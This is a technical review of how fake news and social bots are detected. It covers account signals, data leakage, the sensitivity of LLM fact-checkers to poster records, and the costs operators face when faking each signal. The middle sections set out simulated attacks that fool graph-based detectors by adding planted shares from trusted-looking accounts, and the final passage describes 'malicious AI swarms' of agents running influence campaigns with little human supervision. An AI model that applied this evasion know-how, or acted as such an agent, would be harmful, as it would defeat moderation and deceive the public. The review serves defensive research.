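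Shu and colleagues split their stories at random, as did many studies of this period, so their gains from profiles are probably larger than a live system would get. Karn and Jensen also split at random. A fair ablation has to prevent leakage through both accounts and publishers, because leakage through accounts makes account signals look more useful than they are, while leakage through publishers raises the score of text alone and makes account signals look less useful.

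### Waiting for shares

Evidence about a story's sharers builds up one account at a time. Suppose that bots make up 30% of the sharers of false stories and 20% of the sharers of true ones. After n shares, the observed share of bots typically differs from the true share p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.2, the random variation is 13 points after 10 shares, 4 points after 100 and 2 points after 400. The 10-point gap between true and false stories is therefore smaller than the random variation after 10 shares but fairly clear after 100. Researchers measured gaps of three points or less in FakeNewsNet. Reducing the random variation to one point would take about 1,600 shares, but the PolitiFact graphs average about 130 sharers.

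Savatteri and colleagues varied the number of tweets per story from 2 to 40 and found that the F1 score for detecting false stories barely changed (its correlation with the number of tweets was −0.03). The model can therefore work quickly, but it probably isn't learning much from patterns of sharing, which should become clearer with more tweets. It may rely mostly on the tweets' text, since the first few tweets already give the gist of the story. The experiment left out retweets. Monti and colleagues' network, which depends more on how a story spreads, needed about two hours of sharing.

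Early shares of a story may be more informative than later ones. Kim and colleagues counted a share as early if it came within 30 minutes of publication for PolitiFact stories or 5 minutes for GossipCop stories. Users' early shares were more consistently all true or all false than their late ones. Part of this could be an artefact of small numbers, since a user with only one early share always counts as all true or all false.

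Other timing features are available only in hindsight. In their work on propagation networks, Shu and colleagues found that less time passed between the first and last tweets about a false story than about a true one. A classifier can't measure that span until people have stopped sharing the story.

### Users without a history

Waiting for more shares doesn't help if the classifier has never seen the accounts that share a post. Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) studied such "cold users" in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, using Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. They sorted 583,305 posts by date, trained on the oldest 70% and tested on the newest 20%, so that no model trained on posts newer than those it was tested on.

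Their system represents each known user as 128 numbers computed from who replied to whom during the training period, and uses no profile data. A graph neural network combines these numbers with the text of the post and its comments. For users it has not seen, a basic version of the system uses the average of all known users' numbers, while the full version estimates the numbers from similar posts and comments. The table shows accuracy with GraphSAGE, which performed best of three graph networks on posts without known users.

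| Users on the post whom the system knows | Test posts | Always answering "true" | Text only | Text and known users | With estimates for new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 74% | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 79% | 83% | 90% | 88% |
| None | 21,397 | 59% | 69% | 69% | 76% |

User history added seven points on posts where the system had history for some of the users, and nothing where it had history for none of them. With the other two graph networks, the basic version did worse than text alone on posts without any user history (63% against 66%, and 65% against 68%). These posts make up 18% of the test set, and 41% of them are false, compared with 26% of the posts where the system had history for more than half of the users.

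The full version estimates a new poster's numbers by finding training posts with similar text and averaging the numbers of the users who wrote them. For a new commenter, it looks for similar comments under similar posts. This raised accuracy by seven points on posts without known users, but the estimate contains no information about the new account itself. The method gets more out of the text by inferring what kind of user usually writes such things, so a person who comments twice can get two different sets of numbers.

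The gain from known users may partly reflect how Fakeddit is labelled. Zhou and colleagues note that the labels apply to whole subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, so every post in a forum gets the same true or false label. If a user's numbers reveal which forums they visit, they come close to revealing the label. Sorting by date doesn't remove this clue, because a forum can appear in both periods. Zhou and colleagues also found that a simple word-count model was 86.9% accurate on Fakeddit, slightly better than the published result for a much larger language model. One of its strongest clues was "psbattle", a tag from a forum for photo-editing contests.

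Karnam and colleagues also tested GossipCop, where the labels belong to individual articles. There the users' numbers raised accuracy by three points with each graph network, for example from 92% to 95%. Only 16 of the 1,094 test stories had no known users, too few to test separately. The version without users' numbers still used sharers' earlier tweets as well as the text of the stories. Those tweets were already summarised as numbers for each sharer in the UPFD collection, which supplied the data. The three-point gain therefore measures only what the record of interactions adds to those tweets.

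Both tests used all the comments or shares in the datasets. A classifier working in the first minutes after a post appears would have fewer users to look up and would be more likely to find no known users. Of the Fakeddit posts without known users, 80% had discussions of ten or fewer messages, including the post itself.

### Language-model fact-checkers

Newer fact-checking systems use a large language model that searches the web for evidence. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how adding account signals changes the accuracy of such a system. The agent in *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025), a typical example, has tools to search the web, assess the credibility of sources and check numerical claims, but none to look up the account that posted the claim.

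The language models in Karnam and colleagues' study had no access to search or account data. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was 63% accurate on Fakeddit with only the post and 73% with the comments added. Always answering "true" would have scored 74%. On posts without known users, the comments raised its accuracy only from 54% to 56%.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, gave language models details of the poster's account, also without search. They attached invented profiles with randomly chosen jobs, ages, follower counts and track records to claims that PolitiFact had rated. In October 2026 they tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

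All seven models judged a claim more likely to be false if two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. Six gave that likelihood on a scale from 0 to 100, and the bad record added between 1.3 and 7.0 points. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead measured the probability that the model gave to the answer "False". The effect there was much larger, enough to raise that probability from 50% to about 75%.

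AlDahoul and Zaki mainly studied bias, testing whether models doubt a claim more when the poster has a lower-status job, such as line cook, than when the poster is an accountant or executive. None of the seven commercial models did, but two open models trained with the Tülu-3 recipe did, by less than one percentage point. A fact-checker with access to profiles can pick up such prejudices along with any useful information.

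The profiles were random, so the posters' records had no connection with the truth of their claims. The experiment shows that language models respond to a bad record, but it could not show that this makes them more accurate. Testing that would require real posters and their real records. Any benefit should be largest for breaking news, where fact-checkers with search often find too little evidence to reach a verdict.

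## What happens when attackers change who shares a post

The tests of what account signals add to text relied on stories whose sharers, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to mislead a classifier. An operator who knows that a platform looks at sharers can leave a false story's text unchanged and instead get more accounts to share it, or make the accounts that already shared it look more respectable.

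### Why averages are fragile

Suppose three accounts share a false story, and a classifier gives them suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. If three accounts scored 0.1 then share it too, the average falls to 0.45. A classifier that flags stories with an average above 0.5 would no longer flag this one, even though the first three accounts are as suspicious as before.

Graph neural networks classify a post partly by combining numbers that represent its sharers, and many use this kind of average to do so. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the weakness using the breakdown point from statistics, which is the smallest share of hostile inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far from where it should be. For the mean of n honest inputs it is 1/(n + 1), because one added extreme input is enough.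 For the median it is one half. A suspicion rating can't go below 0, which limits the harm one account can do, but the numbers inside a neural network often have no such limit.

Chen and colleagues tested how well GCN, a common graph network, predicts the topics of scientific papers in two collections linked by citations. For each paper, they tried adding or deleting every possible link, one at a time. Adding a link could change the prediction for 80% of the papers in one collection and 85% in the other, while deleting one could do so for only 14%. The papers averaged about four links each, so a single new link had a large influence. The prediction for a story with thousands of sharers should be harder to change.

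GCN makes matters worse by dividing by the square root of the link counts, which gives an account less weight the more it has shared. GCN also links each node to itself, so an account that has shared one story has 2 links, and one that has shared 49 has 50. The first account therefore gets √(50/2) = 5 times as much weight, although there is far less evidence about it.

### Simulated attacks on sharer graphs

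Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, simulated an attacker on the PolitiFact and GossipCop stories. They built one sharer graph for each collection, with 581 stories and about 1.07 million shares for PolitiFact, and 10,333 stories and about 3.08 million shares for GossipCop. They trained three graph networks, GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, on the unaltered data. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

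The attacker could add shares but not delete any, and controlled three types of account. The researchers selected all of these accounts from real users in the data, based on their sharing records.

| Simulated type | Cost | Sharing record | Accounts (PolitiFact / GossipCop) | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Low | One story | 100 / 1,000 | 1 |
| Part-automated accounts | Moderate | More than 10 stories | 50 / 500 | 3 |
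| Paid workers | High | More than 20 stories, all true | 20 / 100 | 5 |

The category names are only labels, since nobody checked whether the "bots" were automated. The attacker can add up to 350 shares on PolitiFact, or 0.03% of those already in the graph.

A program learned by trial and error which shares to add. In the main test, the attacker's accounts had already shared the false story, and the program added shares of other posts. In such a graph, an account's numerical representation depends partly on everything it has shared, so sharing credible posts makes the account, and in turn the false story, look more credible. The story's own list of sharers does not change, so a platform that monitors only that list would miss the attack.

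The table shows the share of false stories that each model misclassified. The ordinary error covers true and false stories together.

| Collection | Model | Ordinary error | After random added shares | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | GCN | 13% | 45% | 92% |
| PolitiFact | GAT | 14% | 14% | 33% |
| PolitiFact | GraphSAGE | 20% | 13% | 28% |
| GossipCop | GCN | 17% | 28% | 64% |
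| GossipCop | GAT | 16% | 6% | 21% |
| GossipCop | GraphSAGE | 12% | 25% | 36% |

The last column counts every story that a model got wrong after the attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway. The random additions are the fairest comparison because they cover the same false stories. Compared with them, the attack raised GAT's error rate on PolitiFact from 14% to 33% and GraphSAGE's from 13% to 28%. On GossipCop, GraphSAGE's error rate rose by 11 percentage points. GCN's errors increased far more. Random shares alone greatly increased them on PolitiFact, and after the planned attack GCN did much worse than random guessing. The PolitiFact figures are rough because the test had only 62 stories, true and false together.

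The attack could also make a classifier label true stories as false. GCN mislabeled 89% of the true GossipCop stories after the attack, compared with 22% after random shares were added. On true PolitiFact stories, the attack did no better than random shares (31% against 33%).

Paid workers' accounts, which had shared only true stories, were the most useful to the attacker. On the false PolitiFact stories, 20 paid workers alone raised GCN's error rate to 86%, about as high as 100 bots did (82%). With equal numbers of accounts, the workers did the most damage to all three models. But GAT's error rate was only 8% after an attack by 20 workers, lower than after random additions. A bot score would tend to miss these accounts because they share like ordinary users, and a ranking by past misinformation would miss them because of their good records.

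### How much protection popularity gives

Wang and colleagues also grouped false stories by number of shares. The models misclassified 2% to 6% of the stories with 100 or more shares, compared with 14% to 30% of those with fewer than ten.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. The attacker in this test had only 10 paid workers on PolitiFact and 50 on GossipCop, a fraction of the full force. The 2% to 6% rate is also well below every model's ordinary error rate, so the models were probably better at classifying widely shared stories even before the attack, and the comparison does not isolate the attack's effect.

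The result for little-shared stories matters more to a platform, because every story starts with few sharers and waiting for 100 sharers gives it time to spread.

### How realistic the attacker is

The simulated attacker knew the model's design, though not its learned weights, and could see the whole graph, including which stories were false. Wang and colleagues consider this practical because social media data is public. That claim was easier to defend before X ended free access to its data in 2023. A real operator would also struggle to test attacks on a private model, whose design and training labels are unknown. But the random shares that tripled GCN's error rate on PolitiFact required none of this knowledge.

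The targets were also research models that represented stories and users with an older method of turning words into numbers, and nothing else checked their predictions. In a late-fusion system such as Facebook's TIES, manipulated sharing would affect only part of the final estimate.

Wang and colleagues left out detectors that build a separate graph of how each story spread. They reasoned that an attacker would need many accounts to change such a graph, and that simple checks for outliers would reveal those accounts.

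### An attack that uses communities

Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, simulated a stronger attacker, who first divides the sharer graph into communities of accounts and stories. To find them, a program minimises structural entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random walk along the graph's links is. Each community contributes

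H = −(g / V) · log₂(v / v′)

where V is the total number of link ends in the graph, v the number in the community, v′ the number in the larger community around it, and g the number of links that leave the community. If V and v′ are both 1,000, v is 100 and 10 links leave, H is 0.03 bits. With 60 links leaving, it is 0.20. Low values therefore mark self-contained groups. (The actual program also weights each link by how closely the story resembles the user's earlier posts.)

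The attacker then adds shares to the false story and to true and false stories from the same community. Zeng and colleagues used the same numbers of accounts as Wang and colleagues and also reran the earlier attack on their own versions of the models. The table shows the proportion of false stories that the models misclassified.

| Collection | Model | Earlier attack, as first reported | Earlier attack, re-run | Community attack |
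|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | GCN | 92% | 21% | 31% |
| PolitiFact | GAT | 33% | 30% | 41% |
| PolitiFact | GraphSAGE | 28% | 35% | 41% |
| GossipCop | GCN | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| GossipCop | GAT | 21% | 80% | 90% |
| GossipCop | GraphSAGE | 36% | 13% | 21% |

The community attack beat the re-run of the earlier attack in every row, but the original and re-run results for the earlier attack differ on which model is most robust. In the re-run, GCN went from the weakest model on PolitiFact to the strongest, and GAT's error on GossipCop rose from 21% to 80%. Differences in how the two teams trained their models may explain this. A platform therefore can't choose a safe design from either table. Accuracy before the attack doesn't show which design is safe either, since Zeng and colleagues' GAT was 93% accurate on GossipCop before the attack, compared with 84% for the GAT in the original study.

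Bi-GCN and GCAN, two models designed to analyze how stories spread, did no better. The community attack raised their error rates on false GossipCop stories to 60% and 88%, respectively.

After the community attack, GraphSAGE misclassified 35% of the false PolitiFact stories with 100 or more shares and 44% of those with fewer than ten. Popularity gave less protection here than in Wang and colleagues' smaller test, where the rate for stories with 100 or more shares was 3%.

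### Sturdier ways of combining sharers

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the median or with a trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest values before averaging. The table applies the mean, median and trimmed mean to the sharers rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The trimmed mean drops a quarter of the values from each end, rounded down to a whole number.

| Added accounts rated 0.1 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
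|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The median barely moves while the added accounts are in the minority, but becomes unreliable once they reach half. This is a serious limit for new posts, where a handful of accounts can be the majority. The median also does not reflect suspicious minorities. If two of a story's first seven sharers are known to spread falsehoods repeatedly, that may be the best evidence available, and the median would leave it out.

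*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) develops a smoother alternative, the Soft Medoid, a weighted average that gives a large weight to inputs close to most of the others and almost none to outliers. Like the median, it has a breakdown point of one half. By the paper's measure, it made a graph network 3 times as robust to changed links on one citation network and 5.5 times as robust on another, and 8 times as robust for nodes with few links.

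None of these methods fully deals with accounts that build a clean record. The attacker chooses most of what such an account shares, so even its median story will look credible. A robust average over the accounts that shared the false story still helps if the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

### Defences against attackers who know them

Researchers usually test a defence with attacks designed for an undefended model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) retested seven popular defences with attacks tailored to each. Robustness was 40% lower on average than in the usual tests, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for one defence and three days for another. One defence that used a more robust average kept some of its advantage, but less than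 its developers had reported.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found defences more effective. Its roughly 453,000 experiments used attackers who did not know the defence. Defences cut the average error under one strong attack from 49% to 32%. The best, GNNGuard, filters out links between nodes with dissimilar numerical descriptions. It held errors to about 5% when the attacker could change a single link. But GNNGuard was one of the seven defences that lost robustness to tailored attacks. The relevant estimate depends on how much an attacker can learn about a platform's system, and commercial secrecy helps the defender by limiting this.

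Ngo and colleagues did not use sharer graphs, but two of their other findings are relevant to such graphs. A crude attack that picked links by simple rules, without any model of its target, did best in 19 of 45 tests against defended models. Defences may therefore remove the advantage of sophisticated attackers more reliably than they stop simple ones. Without any defence, the attacks changed the predictions for only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, so Ngo and colleagues suggest protecting poorly connected nodes first, which on a platform would be posts with few shares.

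On one of the networks Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, the defence GNNGuard removed every link, and no attack had any effect. A model that ignores the graph is immune to changes in it, so the researchers count a defence as useful only while it beats such a model. This standard is hard to meet on the benchmark stories because connections added little in Karn and Jensen's tests, though a platform with richer data might lose more by dropping them. Even without connections, a classifier that averages over a story's sharers is still vulnerable, because attackers can shift that average by changing who shares.

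### Training on attacks

Adversarial training attacks the model repeatedly while it learns. Instead of minimising its errors on the real graph G, training solves

min over θ of [ max over G′ in B(G) of loss(θ, G′) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and B(G) for all the altered graphs that the attacker could produce within a budget. The model learns to do well on the worst of them.

Zeng and colleagues took a simpler approach, adding the shares from their simulated attacks to the graph and retraining all five models on it. The community attack still cut the average probability that the models gave to false GossipCop stories from 84–93% to 54–62%, but the drop was about 42% smaller than without retraining. Although the averages stay above 50%, many individual stories probably fall below it.

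That improvement may not carry over to new stories, because the retraining graph contained the attacks on the test stories. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show that a model trained on a graph that includes the test nodes can achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph and ignoring every change. They found that most of the gains in an influential earlier study came from information about the test nodes that had leaked into training.

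When Gosch and colleagues tested on unseen nodes, adversarial training helped, but only if the model could learn how much to rely on a node's neighbours. With such a model, accuracy on a citation network fell about a quarter as much under attack as it did with standard training. Gosch and colleagues also criticise the attack budgets in earlier studies as unrealistic. These budgets limited only the total number of changes, so an attacker could replace a node's entire neighbourhood. For sharer graphs, a sensible budget would limit new shares both per post and per account.

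*CogniDir* (2025) reports similar results for comments. Adding three malicious comments to a story roughly doubled a detector's failure rate, from 14.5% to 28.7%, and training on such comments reduced the average failure rate to 11.6%. Again, the training attacks resembled the test attacks, and an operator could use a different kind.

### Limiting accounts and watching the clean ones

A platform can also cap the weight of any one account. Suppose the three suspicious sharers, rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, have a weight of 1 each, and one highly trusted account rated 0.1 has a weight of 3. The weighted average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 3 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.45, the same as if three accounts rated 0.1 had joined. With a cap of 1, the average is 0.63 and the story stays flagged. Geisler and colleagues proved that the weighted Soft Medoid limits how far hostile inputs can move the result as long as they have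 less total weight than the honest ones, so a cap raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. A cap does little against an operator with hundreds of accounts, and it would correct the extra weight GCN gives newcomers only if it also reduced their weights.

Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor seemingly good users as closely as suspected bots, and that they track both a story and what else its sharers do. They also advise using several different models, since no single model resisted every attack. Their concern about seemingly good users is realistic, because Russian accounts have posed as American local newspapers and posted true stories.

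Most accounts with clean records belong to people who share accurate stories, so treating a clean record as suspicious would produce many false alarms. Similarity networks might catch some hired accounts, but having one false story in common is weak evidence that two accounts are working together.

A less intrusive rule would fix each account's record at the moment it shares a story, so that nothing it shares later can improve the story's rating. This would block the attacks that add credible shares later. It would not stop an operator who prepared the accounts in advance, but preparing them takes longer and costs more.

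## How bot operators adapt and which signals last

A signal stays useful to a defender as long as faking it takes more effort or money than the operation is worth to the operator. Rewriting a false story takes almost no effort, but building up respectable accounts to share it takes months. The table lists the main signals from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Signal | What faking it takes | What a defender may still see |
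|---|---|---|
| Text | A language model, at a tiny cost per post | Faint traces that add up over many posts |
| Profile | Filling in a few fields once per account | Very little |
| Timing | Believable activity on every account for as long as it runs | Accounts that act alike or change abruptly |
| Account age | Years of waiting, or somebody else's old account | A break between the account's past and its present |
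| Real connections | Attention from people outside the network | Links that run mostly among the network's own accounts |
| Devices and network addresses | Separate equipment and connections for each account | Records that several accounts share |

This order is a judgement based on how platforms work, not on measurements of operators' costs. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) also describes text as easy to fake, and profile data and connections as harder. Katyal separates the profile data an operator can choose, such as the biography and picture, from the platform's record of when the account opened and how much it has posted, which the operator can't edit.

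Signals that are harder to fake are generally also harder for outsiders to access. For example, only the platform can see which device sent a post, though anyone can read the text. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that platforms have also made it harder to collect account data beyond the text. Researchers outside the platforms therefore depend more and more on text, the easiest signal to fake.

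### Text

Older bots often repeated themselves or wrote clumsily. Ferrara argued in 2023 that these habits came from the templates and small language models of the time, so they would disappear as the tools improved. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested whether a detector could keep up if it trained on realistic machine-written posts. They had language models write what a given Reddit or Telegram user might have posted in a given discussion, then paired each result with the user's real message. The dataset contains 263,594 pairs, built from 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users in 17 languages.

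They then tested the detectors on messages from new users in their own data and on fox8, the network that accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals. No detector in the table had been trained on fox8.

| Detectors | AUC on single posts, own data | AUC on single posts, fox8 | AUC on whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general methods that need no training | 0.65–0.68 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.67–0.81 |
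| Two models trained on earlier collections of machine-written posts | 0.60–0.70 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Three models trained on the new pairs | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.94–0.99 |

The new training data helped a lot, but on single posts from a real botnet even the best models were only moderately good. They did much better on whole accounts, where the researchers averaged the scores of all of an account's posts. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for bots and humans, and posts are independent, averaging n posts gives

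AUCₙ = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.72 for one post, the formula gives 0.90 for five posts and 0.995 for twenty. The measured figure for twenty posts was about 0.97. Posts by the same account aren't independent, so the gain is smaller: a person whose style looks machine-written will look that way in most of their posts.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the fox8 bots predate current text generation, and that researchers found them only because the bots had given themselves away. Posts from the larger of the study's two language models were harder to detect than posts from the smaller one (0.961 against 0.978 for the best detector), and posts under 50 characters were harder than posts over 150 (0.92 against 0.99). The same detector scored only 0.73 on Chinese.

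A bigger problem is that machine-written text is becoming a weaker sign of a bot. The Reddit messages in the collection end in 2018, before people could ask a chatbot to polish or translate a comment. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite research that found a substantial rise in machine-written text on social media since 2022, and some of that text must come from ordinary users. Orenstein and Birman showed that language models used as detectors can also be fooled.

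### Adding up weak text signals

Averaging detector scores over an account's posts fails if the operator spreads a campaign across many accounts that each post once or twice. A defender can instead add up the scores over a topic or a period. Suppose genuine users write 1,000 posts an hour about an election, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of them. A campaign adds 200 machine-written posts, of which the detector catches half, so it now flags 200 of 1,200 posts. If all 1,200 were genuine, it would flag about 120, give or take 10, so the excess is nearly eight times the usual variation. This makes the campaign obvious, although half of the flagged posts are genuine and the scores don't show which ones. A campaign of only 20 posts would add about 10 flags, too few to distinguish from the usual variation.

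In experiments reported in *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) also found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it released a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

Christian Grimme, a member of that team, extended the approach in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, November 2026). He mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and compared several detectors that score single messages. A RoBERTa-based detector performed best. When he combined its scores by user, topic and time window, the small planted campaigns showed up as clear patterns. He also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of machine-written content and coordinated activity.

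The planted campaigns are the stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages were artificial. Real posts seldom come with a record of how their authors wrote them. A rise in the scores during an election could come from covert campaigns, or from official campaign staff or supporters using chatbots.

### Profiles

Profile fields cost little to fill in, yet they can look like the best signal in tests. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, built a detector for bots that write with language models. It uses three kinds of data:

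- the profile, from the biography and opening date to follower counts and privacy settings
- the sequence of original posts, reposts and replies, and how far software can compress it (repetitive sequences compress well)
- the scores that two detectors of machine-written text give to the account's posts

The system was 98.46% accurate on fox8 and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24, a collection of simulated bots and genuine users. Wang and colleagues' ablation suggests that combining signals does not explain these results, although they credit the combination.

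| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Actions and text scores, no profile | 92.76% | 78.25% |
| Text scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

The profile alone did as well as the full system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. Adding the scores for machine-written text, which the researchers present as a main innovation, gave no measurable improvement over the profile alone.

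Profiles probably did so well because of how researchers assembled the data. The human accounts in the fox8 collection come from four earlier collections dated 2017 to 2019, so they all existed by 2019, while the botnet came to light in 2023. If many of its accounts were newer, creation date alone would separate most bots from humans. An operator could not change those dates, but a live detector would also have to classify genuine users who joined recently. BotSim-24 has a different weakness, since its bots never had to fool a real platform or real people.

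### Timing and changes in behaviour

An operator has to keep an account's activity believable for as long as the account runs. A fixed schedule reveals bots, and attempts to vary it can too. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accounts' behavior changes from one period of activity to the next.

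Their program writes an account's history as a string of symbols, much as Digital DNA does, with extra symbols for pauses and for the kind of content in each post. It cuts the string into segments, for example wherever the user paused for over an hour, and computes the distance between segments. One of the two distances they tried is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the symbol counts. If a user makes two posts and two reposts in one session and four reposts in the next, the distance is

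1 − (2·0 + 2·4) / (√8 · √16) = 0.29

If the second session consists of four replies, the two sessions have nothing in common and the distance is 1. The other measure compares how well a compression program shrinks the two segments together and separately, so it also reflects the order of actions.

The program sorts an account's distances into ten bins for actions and ten for content. The classifier uses only these 20 numbers and labels a new account according to the known accounts with the most similar numbers.

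Genuine users' distances mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3. Some groups of bots hardly changed, and others changed drastically, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose. The Russian account that posed as the Republican Party of Tennessee switched suddenly between human-looking and repetitive behavior.

| Test | Behaviour change (F1) | Best alternative (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans from older collections | 0.86 | 0.92 (Botometer version 4) |
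| 32 state-linked campaigns on Twitter, average | 0.88 | 0.76 (matching posting times) |
| fox8 | 0.94 | 0.99 (matching reposts or posting times) |

Botometer's lead is modest given that it used over 1,000 features, some of which outsiders can no longer collect. In the campaign test, methods that look for shared reposts and shared hashtags averaged 0.53 and 0.56, below the 0.67 that flagging every account would score in a test with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts.

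That test was easier than finding a new campaign, however. The researchers classified each account with a model trained on all the other accounts in the same campaign, and they reported results for the settings that worked best on the test data. A platform facing an unknown operation would have neither advantage. Results for single campaigns ranged from 0.71 for one from Qatar to 1.00 for one from China and one from Venezuela.

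Genuine accounts also show abrupt breaks in behavior, for example when someone returns after a year's silence to post about a war or hands the account to an assistant. A defender can use such a break as a reason to look at an account, but it is weak grounds for suspending it.

### Account age and history

The best-known argument for relying on an account's history is a test that Katyal published in June 2026. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, 24 features of an account's profile and history gave an AUC of 0.977, while 12 features of its biography and one sample post gave 0.830. Combining the two sets gave 0.981.

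Katyal then used a program to remove obvious markers from the bots' posts, such as surplus links and words in capitals, until the posts matched human averages. On held-out data, the text model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, which replaced the text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, the AUC fell to 0.466, worse than guessing. The history model's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

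The history model's results could not have changed, because the attack altered only text and none of the model's inputs depend on text. The test therefore doesn't measure how the model would perform against an operator who tried to fake history. Katyal also didn't use a language model for the rewriting. A language model would change vocabulary and phrasing too, which the 12 text features barely measure.

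A second problem is that the human accounts were much more prominent than the bots. Among the humans, 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The geometric mean follower count was about 9,800 for humans and 175 for bots, and few ordinary users have 9,800 followers. In Katyal's ablation, removing the badge and the other yes-or-no profile fields lowered the AUC by only 0.001, but the model could still recognise prominence from follower counts.

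This question remains open because no one has tested the model on a second labelled dataset. Katyal ran it on 100 unlabelled accounts from the public TwiBot-20 sample and inspected those with the highest scores. They had almost no followers and few posts, which fits a person who has just joined as well as it fits a bot.

The data also date from 2017 and 2018. X began selling verification in late 2022, so a badge is now weaker evidence about an account. Katyal recognises this and advises against relying on badges.

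The test's threat model, which sets out what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, leaves out two ways of getting around account age. Operators can use bought or stolen accounts that other people opened years ago, or they can let their own accounts age. Katyal expects bought and stolen accounts to show a break, such as six quiet years of hobby posts followed by six weeks of political messages. The method from Ariyarathne and colleagues could in principle detect such a break, but they did not test it separately on accounts that operators had taken over from genuine users. Accounts that operators have aged themselves might show no break.

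Account history is still a better basis for detection than text, because operators can't pay to make an account age faster, and old accounts cost more than new ones. But the figure of 0.977 measures how well history separates prominent people from the bots of 2017, and is weak evidence of how well it would catch a determined operator today.

### Real connections and platform records

Accounts in a network can easily follow and repost one another, as the fox8 bots did. Attention from people outside the network is much harder to get, and most tweets by the networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections got no likes.

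A connection is stronger evidence when it comes from a user with an independent history. Even then, an operator may win over genuine followers with harmless posts. Attackers also manipulate connections by adding shares to mislead a graph neural network.

Platform records are the hardest signals to fake because accounts that one person runs from one office tend to share devices, addresses or payment details. Operators do disguise some of this, for instance by hiding their location. But a platform can compare many records at once, so an operator has to keep all of them separate for the whole life of the network. One mistake can link the accounts, as shared email domains did for the Russian network that the US Justice Department exposed.

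A platform could share a reduced form of these records with outside developers, for instance by labelling an account as probably connected to a removed network without saying why. Researchers would then have a strong signal that they couldn't check.

### Operations that mix people and software

Ranking signals by what they cost to fake assumes that an operator has to fake all of them. If real people take part, many of the signals are genuine. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes operations in which software drafts, translates and varies the messages, and people choose among them, adapt them to local conditions and post them. These people, who may be paid influencers, activists or ordinary supporters, have old accounts, real followers and their own phones.

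A bot detector would find no automation in accounts run by real people with good posting histories, and an account-history model would rate them as trustworthy. Coordination may still show if many people post variants of the same message within a short time. Openly organized campaigns produce the same pattern, though, so a defender would need evidence of who supplies the messages.

Schroeder and colleagues consider these mixed operations a more immediate risk than fully automated ones. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. Their paper focuses on Africa, where AI tools perform poorly in many local languages. Language models may write unconvincing posts in these languages, but moderation software trained on little data may also miss those posts or flag harmless ones. Operators with local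 helpers can compensate for weak tools more easily than platforms without local moderators.

### Groups of AI agents

The newer concern is that software could take over the planning as well. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses its own next steps towards a goal. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as several such agents that keep persistent identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue an influence goal together, with some independence from human direction. They arrange AI-assisted operations on four levels:

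1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many invented personas post coordinated content, largely under human direction.
3. Agents respond to engagement by changing messages or targets, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

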